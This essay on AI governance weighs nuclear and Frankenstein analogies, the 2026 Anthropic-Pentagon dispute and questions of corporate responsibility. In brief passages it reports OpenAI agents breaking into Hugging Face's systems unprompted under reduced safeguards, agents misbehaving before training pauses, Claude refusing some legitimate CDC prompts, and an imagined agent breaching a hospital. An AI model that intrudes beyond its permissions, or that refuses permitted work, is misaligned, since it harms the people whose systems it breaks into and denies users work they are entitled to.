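American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin set out this history, which neither side disputes, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

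Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary (the Trump administration calls him the secretary of war), met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company three days. If it still refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

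In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that the government makes military decisions but refused two uses of AI, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. He argued that today's AI isn't reliable enough to choose and attack targets with no human involved, though he thought fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind, because the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, "automatically and at massive scale".

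Anthropic is well placed to make the argument about weapons, because it has tested Claude and knows some of the ways it fails. A general should listen to an engineer who says that a bridge can't carry a tank. The argument about surveillance depends on a view of what a democracy should allow, and Amodei has no more authority on that than any other citizen. He could reply, as Franck and his colleagues did in 1945, that people who know what a new technology can do have a duty to speak up. But Amodei could also refuse to sell the technology, while Franck's group could only give advice.

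Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted by the German broadcaster DW, said the military had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and didn't want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the two sides largely agreed on what the military would do with Claude, and their dispute was over whether a supplier could hold the military to those limits.

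On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and wrote, "WE will decide the fate of our Country". Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk and forbade military contractors to do any business with it. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that no punishment would change its position and that it would go to court.

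The government had a more sober argument than these posts suggest. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, testified that Anthropic's leaders had told him the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception. A commander under attack can't wait for a supplier to answer. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, that an essential supplier creates "operational uncertainty" whenever it reserves control over lawful military uses.

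Lin ruled against the government on 27 August. The law in her case defines a supply chain risk as a risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would or could do either. Once the military has installed a copy of Claude, Anthropic can't see the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat in his memo, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. Lin concluded that the government could choose another supplier but had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it.

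Hegseth had also used another law, and in that case an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas cited the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

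Lin's finding doesn't rule out Katsas's worry. A company that has no way to switch a model off may still have trained it to refuse certain requests, and the model keeps that training after delivery. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic helped fix the problem. The Pentagon tests each model before using it, which should catch many such refusals, though perhaps not one that appears only in a situation nobody thought to test. Oppenheimer had no comparable influence after delivery, because he couldn't have built a bomb that worked only on certain targets.

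### The privately owned bomb

Torenberg published his essay in March 2026, while the dispute was fresh. He asks readers to imagine being President Truman in mid-1945, facing the prospect of invading Japan, when Oppenheimer calls. In this version, Oppenheimer runs the McBombalds Corporation, a venture-backed company that makes fast food and nuclear weapons. It has two bombs in stock, and Truman wants to buy them.

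In Torenberg's hypothetical, Oppenheimer says his company's board isn't comfortable with using atomic bombs on Japanese cities. The company would stage a demonstration in international waters, or sell Truman a bomb with a kill switch that disarms it over any populated area. It would also keep its own arsenal and could turn off the kill switch whenever it liked. Torenberg admits that the right answer isn't obvious. But he thinks that if AI is as powerful as Amodei believes, Americans are already in Truman's position. He argues that anyone who would deny the government the technology must explain who deserves it more, and that until then "America is all we have."

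Torenberg works for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in the weapons maker Anduril and in AI companies, including Anthropic's rival OpenAI. The firm could gain if military customers left Anthropic, which is a reason to check his argument carefully, though parts of it are sound.

Torenberg's Oppenheimer asks for roughly what the Franck Report recommended, a demonstration before any attack on a city. Many people admire that report, and those who do may hope the McBombalds board stands firm. The terms sound outrageous in Torenberg's version because they come from a company that can enforce them. He has found a real difference between advice and a veto, but he hasn't shown that the advice was bad.

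The story fits the actual dispute less well. Anthropic had no kill switch, as Lin found, only a contract whose terms it couldn't enforce by technical means. Conditions would also have been much harder for Truman to tolerate, because he had no other supplier. If he refused them, he would have had to invade Japan or find some other way to end the war without the bomb. Hegseth had other suppliers, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

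The podcaster Wiblin (2026) gives the best reply to the private-bomb argument, though he was answering other people who had made it. He argues that if the government believed AI companies were building something like private nuclear weapons, it would worry about all of them, ask Congress for new laws and try to stop designs leaking to China. Instead it punished one company over a contract and offered looser terms to that company's competitors, who would be just as dangerous if the theory were true. He adds that the government accepted contract termination conditions from OpenAI that it had supposedly found intolerable from Anthropic.

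Wiblin's reply shows that the government wasn't acting on Torenberg's argument, but the argument could still be correct. The arsenal is the part of the thought experiment that remains troubling, because Anthropic and OpenAI keep their strongest models for themselves, at least for a while, and a military contract doesn't affect how they use those models. Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* treats the dispute as a power struggle between corporation and state, and its title suggests regulation, a more consistent remedy than Hegseth's. In July 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which gave the government ownership of the country's bomb material and put a civilian commission in charge of it. A Truman who took McBombalds seriously would have asked for a similar law covering every bomb company instead of seeking a better contract with one of them.

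The phrase "all lawful uses" also assumes that the law addresses the use in question. In 1945 no law dealt specifically with atomic bombs. Amodei complained of a similar gap in the law on surveillance, and the natural answer is for Congress to write the missing law. Until it does, someone else has to decide, and Hegseth and Amodei each thought it should be him.

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst quoted in Gruber (2026), wrote that if a private company built nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the United States would "absolutely be incentivized to destroy that company". Wiblin thinks this may well be a good prediction, but that Thompson goes from predicting the punishment to excusing it.

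Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, argued on democratic grounds that even a harmless-looking term, such as a ban on targeting innocent civilians, requires someone to decide who counts as a civilian. He wanted elected leaders to decide this rather than executives. Wiblin agrees that this could be a good reason to find another supplier. But he thinks a democracy also has to let people decline work they object to, and he cites a poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to favour letting AI companies restrict military use as letting the military do what it wants. In *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute* (2026), Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, called Anthropic's two limits "commonsense policies".

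Galloway later imagined a similar scenario to Torenberg's, in which Oppenheimer sells bombs to the Emirates and Procter & Gamble. Galloway's imagined company will sell to anybody, whereas Torenberg's is too choosy about its customer. Galloway wants the government to regulate the companies, but he compares founders who ask for this after becoming billionaires to a Dr Frankenstein who begs everyone to rein in his monster "while creating new self-replicating monsters". Both men think a private owner of the bomb would have too much power, but Torenberg's conclusion would give the military more freedom to use AI, while Galloway's would restrict the companies.

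### Power in one person's hands

Torenberg makes readers choose between Truman and Oppenheimer. Gibbons thinks most nuclear analogies mislead policymakers and finds them useful only for showing how dangerous it is to give one person so much responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch from anywhere on Earth without anyone else's agreement. Polls show that most Americans are uncomfortable with this power, and members of Congress have proposed a law to limit it for first strikes. Gibbons sees a similar problem when the head of an AI company decides to release a model that could eventually harm millions of people.

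She distinguishes launching nuclear weapons from releasing a model. A launch could kill huge numbers of people within half an hour, whereas a released model does harm later, when other people use it maliciously. The delay gives a company more time to react, but it also makes the decision to release feel less serious than it is. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release, which lets anyone with an account use the model.

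The president's control of the bomb began as a restraint. Under the order of 25 July 1945, the air force was to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready, without asking again. On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, Truman stopped this and required his own express approval for the next one. This was safer than requiring nobody's consent. Similarly, a chief executive's approval of each release is probably better than a product team's approval on a deadline, but the president's example suggests that people may regret relying on one person's approval. A company could also require the consent of someone outside it, as some nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch.

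In mid-2023, Altman told AI scientists in Beijing that controlling advanced AI "requires the best minds from around the world". Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema, then feared that Washington would punish Altman for urging cooperation with a rival country, as it had punished Oppenheimer.

Amodei was the one punished, and for a different offence. He can hardly have seemed soft on China, since he says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The government's reasons resembled those it gave in 1954, when the Atomic Energy Commission found flaws in Oppenheimer's character but did not accuse him of leaking secrets. In the California case, the government backed away from its claim that Anthropic could tamper with deployed models. Lin found that its only remaining reason was a loss of "trust", which officials blamed on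 the company's criticism of them in the press.

But Oppenheimer was vindicated long after his death, while Anthropic won in one court within six months. Officials had called the company a threat, yet only weeks later, by April, they were discussing how to use its new model, Mythos. Anthropic was harder to discard than Oppenheimer because the government wanted its product, whereas it no longer needed his advice.

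### Karp and the Vienna conference

Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, used Oppenheimer to argue for building AI weapons. His essay "Our Oppenheimer Moment" appeared in the New York Times in July 2023, a few days after Nolan's film opened. Karp thought his generation, like the atomic scientists, had to choose whether to keep developing a technology whose power it didn't yet understand. He argued that it should, because America's adversaries would not stop to debate the matter. He criticised Silicon Valley engineers who were happy to build consumer products but refused to work for the military. He also wanted some limits, such as barriers to keep AI programs from connecting themselves to power grids and air traffic control.

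Nine months later the Austrian government held a conference in Vienna on autonomous weapons, with delegates from more than a hundred countries. The foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, said the present generation was facing its Oppenheimer moment. He concluded, contrary to Karp, that governments should agree on rules quickly and make sure that humans, not machines, decide who lives and who dies.

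Karp and Schallenberg were both thinking of the time before a weapon spreads, when choices matter most, but they disagree about what rivals will do. Karp fears that other countries would break any agreement, leaving a country that kept it weaker and nobody safer. But if enough countries would keep an agreement, his advice would start a race that all of them could have avoided. The history of the bomb doesn't settle this. A supporter of Karp can credit deterrence for the fact that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. A supporter of Schallenberg can answer that the arms race came close to disaster several times, and that the treaties that eventually slowed it would have been more useful earlier.

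Amodei's position lies between theirs. He would sell AI to the military for most purposes, and offered to help the Pentagon make autonomous weapons more reliable, but wouldn't supply them yet. Karp could accept much of that, but a government that wanted a permanent ban on weapons without human control could not, because Amodei would drop his objection once the technology improved.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN meetings in Geneva since 2014, but progress has been slow, and the United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules. Karp and those who agree with him can keep building these weapons while the talks continue.

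### A Manhattan Project for AI

American officials have mostly treated the Manhattan Project as a model to repeat. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Gibbons also quotes Energy Secretary Chris Wright calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. His department later posted that AI was the next Manhattan Project and that "THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN", according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*.

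Calling an AI programme a Manhattan Project doesn't specify who would be in charge. General Groves ran the original project, and the government owned the bombs it produced. The commission proposed long-term contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, which would leave the models privately owned unless the contracts said otherwise. That could reproduce the McBombalds problem at public expense. *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes something closer to the wartime arrangement. It notes that the Army built and guarded the secret cities so that the scientists could work, and proposes that the Army take on a similar role again.

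State ownership would answer Torenberg's objection, since the government would no longer need a company's permission. Anyone who shares Amodei's worry about surveillance would like it less, because the same officials would build the system, use it and decide what counts as lawful. Secrecy would make this worse. In 1945 Groves could stop a petition from reaching the President, and few people outside the project knew about the bomb.

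Gibbons objects to the haste. She wants to give the government time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and a race against China uses up that time.

### The plans of 1946

Oppenheimer thought no single country should control the bomb. In early 1946 Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, appointed a group of consultants to draft a plan for the international control of atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led the group. Oppenheimer, its leading physicist, did the most to shape its report, which the government published in March.

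The consultants thought it would be useless to ban the bomb and send inspectors to check. Countries would want uranium and reactors for electricity, and the same mines and plants could supply a weapon. An inspector would therefore have to work out what a government secretly meant to do with a legal factory. They proposed to remove that difficulty by changing who owned the factory:

- An international Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant, such as those that enriched uranium or made plutonium. Countries could still do safer work, including most research and medicine.
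- If inspectors found a country running an enrichment plant of its own, they wouldn't need to guess at its intentions, because the plant itself would break the rules.
- The authority would spread its plants among many countries. If one government seized those on its territory, the others would have similar plants nearby and perhaps a year's warning before the first bomb.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June. Baruch added swift punishment for any country that broke the rules, and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only in stages, as the controls came into force. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban and destroy all atomic bombs immediately and discuss controls afterwards.

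Neither side was willing to make the first concession. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have lost their advantage before they knew whether anyone was cheating. Baruch's plan required the Soviets to open their country to inspectors and give up their programme while the Americans still had bombs. The United States also tested two more bombs at Bikini that July, during the talks. The UN's atomic commission approved Baruch's plan at the end of December, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and it was never adopted. Stalin was already building a bomb and might have rejected any version, so it's unclear how much Baruch's changes mattered.

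The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, is much weaker than the agency Oppenheimer had in mind. It owns no mines or enrichment plants on the scale he envisioned. It inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that governments aren't diverting material to weapons. The consultants thought a similar arrangement was inadequate.

### An atomic agency for AI

AI developers who cite the agency as a model are therefore asking for the weaker arrangement. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, cited it when an interviewer asked whether he worried about ending up like Oppenheimer. Altman and others at OpenAI had already made a similar proposal. An AI version of the 1946 plan would go much further, because an international body would own the largest data centres and train the most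 powerful models itself. Few company heads have asked for that, perhaps because it would put their companies out of business.

The article raises three objections to the weaker version. First, AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the technology's most important political use is the bomb. Second, AI has no ingredient that a group of governments can control, as they can with uranium. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have taken large numbers to China, and better methods let developers do more with fewer chips. Third, a single crude atomic bomb changes a country's position overnight, while a slightly better AI model brings only a slight advantage, so there is no obvious threshold for an agency to enforce.

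The objection about chips is the most serious, since an agency can't inspect chips it can't find. But an inspection system can be useful without being perfect. The atomic agency, for example, didn't stop North Korea. Inspectors who watched only the largest data centres would miss many weaker models, but they could still learn who was training the strongest. The objection about where to draw the line is somewhat weaker than it was in 2025, when the article described AI as "not a weapon at all". OpenAI's agents have since broken into another company's systems without anyone directing them to, and an agency could reasonably draw the line at models able to do that.

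AI Frontiers prefers standards and bodies like the International Civil Aviation Organization. Aviation rules work well partly because every government wants aeroplanes to land safely, and most governments probably don't want AI agents to attack hospitals by accident. Governments have less reason to agree on limits to a weapon that might give one of them an advantage, the problem that stalled Baruch and Gromyko's negotiations over the atomic bomb.

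## Whom do these comparisons flatter, and whom do they leave out?

In October 2026 Vanity Fair put Sam Altman first on its New Establishment list. Its global editorial director, Mark Guiducci, told him in an interview that if this was the Manhattan Project, Altman was Oppenheimer, according to 凤凰网's *美媒批OpenAI首席执行官奥尔特曼* (2026), a Chinese summary. Altman answered that AI was the collective work of outstanding scientists and engineers, but added that he didn't want to be falsely modest. In *Από τον Oppenheimer στον Προμηθέα* (2026), a Greek report on the list, LiFO asked who had given a few companies the right to decide how much risk everyone else could bear.

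Peggy Noonan, a Wall Street Journal columnist, replied on 8 October with "Sam Altman Is No Oppenheimer". According to 凤凰网, she argued that the government started and supervised the bomb project because of a war, whereas private companies are racing to build AI with too little public oversight, although they know it could end in catastrophe. She thought the people building it imagined themselves as Oppenheimer but were more like Frankenstein, who at least wasn't competing with another laboratory for the most lucrative stock market listing.

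Noonan is right about the oversight and the money. Her complaint that Altman is a businessman and not a scientist is weaker. Oppenheimer's knowledge of physics gave him no right to decide what to do with the bomb, as his own panel said in June 1945, and the public would have no more say over AI if Altman had a Nobel Prize. Even "Frankenstein" flatters Altman a bit, since Victor discovered the secret of life by himself and Noonan cited engineers who doubt Altman's technical knowledge.

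### Guilt as a boast

Oppenheimer told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1947 that "the physicists have known sin". The mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped design the plutonium bomb, used to say that some people profess guilt to claim credit for the sin, according to a memoir by his friend Stanislaw Ulam. Von Neumann spoke up for Oppenheimer at the 1954 hearing, so he may have meant it only as a joke.

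Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm employs Torenberg, turned the joke into an accusation. In his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", he quoted von Neumann's remark and applied it to people who build or fund AI while warning that it may kill everyone. He asked how else they could claim so much importance for their work without openly boasting, and advised readers to watch their actions, not their words. He added that some people earn their living by warning about AI.

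That is good advice, and it also applies to Andreessen, since his firm's AI investments could gain if governments leave the industry alone.

Don Howard, a philosopher at Notre Dame, wanted more regulation but was also suspicious of technology executives' remorse. In *AI vs The Bomb*, he asked, "isn't it cool to be a giant like Oppenheimer?" He thought an executive who took on that role could "weep crocodile tears" and beg Congress to stop him from doing something he could stop doing himself. He called Altman's 2019 comparison of OpenAI with the Manhattan Project preposterous, because AI developers have neither the physicists' precise goal nor their urgent moral purpose of beating Hitler to the bomb.

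A week after her column on Altman, Noonan asked why AI was invented. She answered "Because we can", and also cited the desire for power and wealth and the pleasure of solving a hard problem. Developers would reply that they hope to cure diseases, and Noonan accepts that the benefits are real. For most people, curing diseases is a weaker reason to hurry than the threat of Hitler was, though perhaps not for someone dying of one of them.

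Shelley understood that remorse can become a form of self-importance. Victor keeps silent at Justine's trial and later tells Walton that "the tortures of the accused did not equal mine", because she had the comfort of being innocent.

Some coverage of AI executives has a similar emphasis. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) dealt with the personal strain of running the company. In *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, Aronoff (2026) argued that this attention is useful to executives, because people discussing an executive's moral character aren't discussing how to regulate his company. She reported that Altman had just told Politico that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. In September he had told the UN Security Council that the risk of losing control of AI was unacceptable.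 The two statements are compatible, since the bad things he meant included hacking and fraud, which are smaller harms than losing control. But people who lose their savings to fraud might want a say in whether the benefits are worth it, no matter how heavily the decision weighs on Altman.

A similar doubt applies to executives who ask for limits on their own industry. In March 2023 Elon Musk joined a call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. That April the economic historian Robert Skidelsky asked in Project Syndicate whether "our contemporary Victor Frankensteins" were sincere or "merely jockeying for position". He had some reason to ask, because Musk had registered a new AI company about two weeks before the call appeared, and a pause would have given it time to catch up.

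The same question came up in November 2026, when OpenAI's leaders called for "evolving limits" on how smart AI can become relative to people (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI leaders urge guardrails so humans 'remain in control'*). One way to judge such a call is by whether the company has made any sacrifice before its rivals do. OpenAI had paused some of its training twice that year without waiting for anyone else. The pauses came after its own agents had misbehaved, so they were partly repairs, but they are still better evidence of the company's commitment than an essay is.

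A selfish motive doesn't make a warning false. If an executive would predict disaster whether or not he believed in it, his prediction isn't evidence either way, and it should leave listeners neither more nor less worried. They need evidence that doesn't depend on his honesty, such as the break-in at Hugging Face or the opinions of people who lose something by speaking.

Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks, as Galloway notes, and Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, left in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He believed at the time that refusing would cost him shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth, although OpenAI later said it wouldn't take them. Von Neumann's joke that people confess to sins to take credit for them doesn't explain why anyone would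 give up that much money. Sacrifice shows that a person is sincere, but sincere people have given up more for predictions that turned out to be wrong.

Howard also made an objection that doesn't depend on anyone's motives, which he called the apocalyptic fallacy. People weigh a risk by multiplying how bad the outcome would be by how likely it is. If someone counts the end of humanity as infinitely bad, the product is infinite even when the probability is one in a trillion, and no benefit can outweigh it. Howard is right that nobody can make sensible policy that way, but one can argue for caution without assuming an infinite loss. A 10 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, a finite loss that is still bad enough to justify caution. People who take that argument seriously should be debating the 10 per cent figure, and Howard, writing in 2023,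 thought there was no scientific basis for any such estimate.

### Who owns the monster?

Garzón, a former Spanish minister, believes the engineers mean what they say. He objects to the picture of AI as an independent being that has escaped its designer. Following the writer Richard Seymour, he argues that an AI system can act only through the equipment, permissions and objectives people give it. If an engineer switches on a model capable of cyberattacks without limiting the damage it can do, the engineer is responsible, however sophisticated the model is. Garzón concludes that humanity isn't about to lose control of AI, because "a minority has always held that control" and everyone else is at the mercy of that minority.

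Part of Garzón's argument rests on the mistaken claim that an AI system's internal objectives are all programmed in advance. Training doesn't work that way, and nobody chose Hugging Face as a target. But someone at OpenAI decided to run the agents with reduced safeguards, which is enough to support his point about responsibility. Garzón himself accepts that a system may behave in unforeseen ways, but says this doesn't excuse whoever deployed it without controls.

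A system can have owners and still escape them, and the law has long dealt with such escapes. In the 1860s an English mill owner named Rylands hired contractors to build a reservoir. The water burst through old mine shafts underneath and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. Rylands hadn't known about the shafts, and the courts in *Rylands v Fletcher* didn't find that he had been careless, but they made him pay because the water had escaped. Under their rule, someone who brings onto his land a thing likely to do mischief if it escapes must keep it in "at his peril". An AI company that announces it may lose control of its system therefore doesn't have much of an excuse, and its critics don't need to deny that the danger is real.

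Garzón would probably answer that public attention is a separate matter from the courts. People watching for a rogue machine may not notice who is getting rich. *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* (Merchant, 2026) makes this complaint about the autumn of 2026, and argues that the fear of rogue superintelligence had left Anthropic and OpenAI "poised for maximal profit". Merchant was writing two days after President Trump told the United Nations that the United States would now call artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence". Trump had refused to slow the industry down, but he chose much the same flattering word as the people who wanted to slow it.

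The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made a version of the argument in a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, which discussed Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and ends up covering the world with strawberry fields. He thought this AI closely resembled a technology company, which also pursues growth without considering whether it should, and suspected that executives imagined such a machine because they were used to running such companies. In the New Yorker in 2023, he compared AI to management consultants, whom a company can hire to recommend the job cuts it already wanted. He pointed out that companies were avoiding responsibility by saying they had only followed the algorithm, even though they had commissioned it.

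Chiang took up accountability again in 2026, in an Atlantic essay on AI consciousness. People are used to blaming conscious beings, so if customers come to think of a chatbot as conscious, its maker may find it easier to blame the chatbot. But that would be a poor defence even if the chatbot were conscious. A company still has to pay when its delivery driver knocks someone down while working, even though the driver is conscious.

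### The problem of many hands

When a company is responsible for a harm, it can be surprisingly hard to say which of its people did anything wrong. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about government officials. We normally blame a person for a harm if they helped cause it and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. In a large organisation, there may be no one who meets both conditions.

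Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers during a test:

- The researcher who trained it assumed that it would run in isolation.
- The engineer who set up the isolation was told that it was a weaker model.
- The tester reduced its safeguards, as the test plan required.
- The manager who approved the plan had read a summary that didn't mention hospitals.

Each of them has a fairly good excuse, and the patients have no one to be angry with.

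One solution is to blame whoever is at the top. This is simple and gives that person a reason to ask better questions, but it can punish a director for something no director could have discovered, and it lets off an engineer who noticed a problem and did nothing. Blaming everyone equally is worse, because it blames the cleaner as much as the director. Thompson preferred to judge each person by what they contributed and what they could have known. On his view, sharing responsibility doesn't reduce it, so a guard who falls asleep is no less to blame if another guard does too.

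Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem to software in a 1996 article. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, some of them fatal. Investigators found programming errors, but also a missing hardware safeguard, poor testing and a manufacturer that was slow to believe the reports. Nissenbaum identified other obstacles to accountability besides the number of people involved. Programmers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while disclaiming liability for it. AI developers have inherited all of these obstacles and face another, because a model's faulty behavior doesn't come from a line of code that someone wrote.

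Stories about Frankenstein and Oppenheimer seem to give one man all the responsibility, which can be unpleasant for him. Altman said in the Vanity Fair interview that people would say the same things about anyone who did his job, because they need a scapegoat for their anxiety, according to Zazoom Social News' *Il futuro secondo Sam Altman* (2026). Some of his harshest critics agree that he is interchangeable. Jacobin's *The Hollow Crown of ChatGPT’s Head Honcho* (2026) argues that the industry will demand scale, speed and freedom from the public interest "no matter who wears the industry crown". Jacobin wants to restrain the industry and Altman mostly wants people to be fairer to him, but both play down how much depends on one person.

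In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he hadn't been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff then threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, and other investors pressed for his return. He was back within five days. The employees and investors evidently didn't think anyone else would do as well. They also showed that they had more power over the company than the board that was supposed to control it. If OpenAI's later decisions turn out badly, the hundreds of people who signed the letter demanding Altman's return will share some of the responsibility with him.

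### The people left out

Oppenheimer's laboratory spent about 4 per cent of the Manhattan Project's money. Most of the rest went on the factories at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State. At its peak the project employed some 125,000 people. At Oak Ridge, young women just out of high school sat at control panels and turned knobs to keep the needles in the right place. Nobody told them they were separating uranium. Miners in the Belgian Congo dug most of the uranium ore.

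These workers made the bomb possible, but most of them can't have been to blame for it in Thompson's sense, because the Army kept them from knowing what they were making. The popular story of a single genius is roughly right on this point, since Oppenheimer did know. But it also leaves out others who knew, including General Groves, the heads of the companies that ran the factories, and the other scientists who understood the work and carried on.

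The Army didn't warn people living near the Trinity site before the test, and evacuated nobody afterwards. It told the newspapers that an ammunition store had blown up. Ash fell on ranches and into the cisterns that held families' drinking water. The National Cancer Institute estimated in 2020 that the fallout had probably caused hundreds of cancers in New Mexico. Congress set up a compensation scheme in 1990 for people downwind of later tests in Nevada, but didn't extend it to those downwind of Trinity until July 2025, 80 years after the explosion.

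Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* doesn't show the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki or their victims. In one scene Oppenheimer watches slides of the injured, and the camera stays on his face. Nolan explained that he had kept to Oppenheimer's point of view, and that Oppenheimer heard about the bombing on the radio like everyone else. This approach is reasonable for a film about one man, but less so as a model for thinking about AI, because it directs attention to how the maker feels about the harm, when the people harmed may care more about medical treatment or compensation. Survivors of the bombings have campaigned for both since the 1950s, and their federation, Nihon Hidankyo, won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize for its work against nuclear weapons.

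AI has its own uncredited workers. Billy Perrigo reported in TIME in January 2023 that OpenAI had used a contractor in Kenya to label passages describing child abuse, murder and torture, to train a filter to keep such material out of ChatGPT. OpenAI paid the contractor $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home between $1.32 and $2. Some told Perrigo that the work had traumatised them. They did more than most people to make ChatGPT safe to use, but had no say over anything else about it.

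Victor gets his materials from graves, the dissecting room and the slaughterhouse, and never wonders whose bodies they were. Developers trained their models on the writing of millions of people, mostly without asking. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a claim by authors whose work it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Those authors could identify their books, but someone who spent ten years answering strangers' questions on a programming forum has contributed to the same models and will probably get nothing.

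Neither story has customers, and the only investor is del Toro's war profiteer, yet both groups matter a good deal for AI. Investors can make a pause expensive, as they did a dismissal, and subscribers help fund the next model. One subscriber's share is tiny, but Glover's bandits could say the same of each bean they took. Still, customers lack the knowledge that an investor can demand before handing over a billion dollars, so it would be odd to blame them nearly as much.

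Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, objects that AI companies are deploying extremely dangerous technologies without people's consent. Users have at least accepted terms of service, even if few of them read the terms, but people who have never opened a chatbot haven't agreed to anything and can still lose money to a caller with a cloned voice.

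## Do these comparisons change what people think or do?

Columnists who argue over whether Altman is an Oppenheimer or a Frankenstein presumably expect the answer to matter to their readers. Gibbons claims that nuclear comparisons misdirect policy, so she expects them to matter to officials too. Researchers have tested hardly any of this directly. The best-known experiments on whether metaphors can change people's minds are about crime, and psychologists still disagree about the results.

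### The beast and the virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short passage about rising crime in an invented city called Addison. For half of them, crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and for the other half it was a virus infecting it. The crime figures were the same in both versions. The students then wrote down what Addison should do. Some proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, and others wanted to deal with causes such as poverty and bad schools. Four more experiments, with people recruited online, varied the wording and the task. The last two columns give the share of answers that favoured enforcement:

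| What readers saw | What they had to do | Beast | Virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several metaphors throughout the passage | Propose a solution | 74% | 56% |
| One word in the first sentence | Propose a solution | 71% | 54% |
| No metaphor, but readers first thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" | Propose a solution | 64% | 65% |
| One word in the first sentence | Choose an issue to investigate | 40% | 22% |
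| One word in the last sentence | Choose an issue to investigate | 31% | 36% |

The word had an effect only when it described crime and came at the start, where it could shape how readers understood everything that followed. If other metaphors work the same way, calling someone an Oppenheimer in a headline will influence readers more than making the same comparison in the final paragraph. Few readers noticed the influence. In the first experiment, only 3 per cent said the metaphor had affected their answer, and most said the crime figures had.

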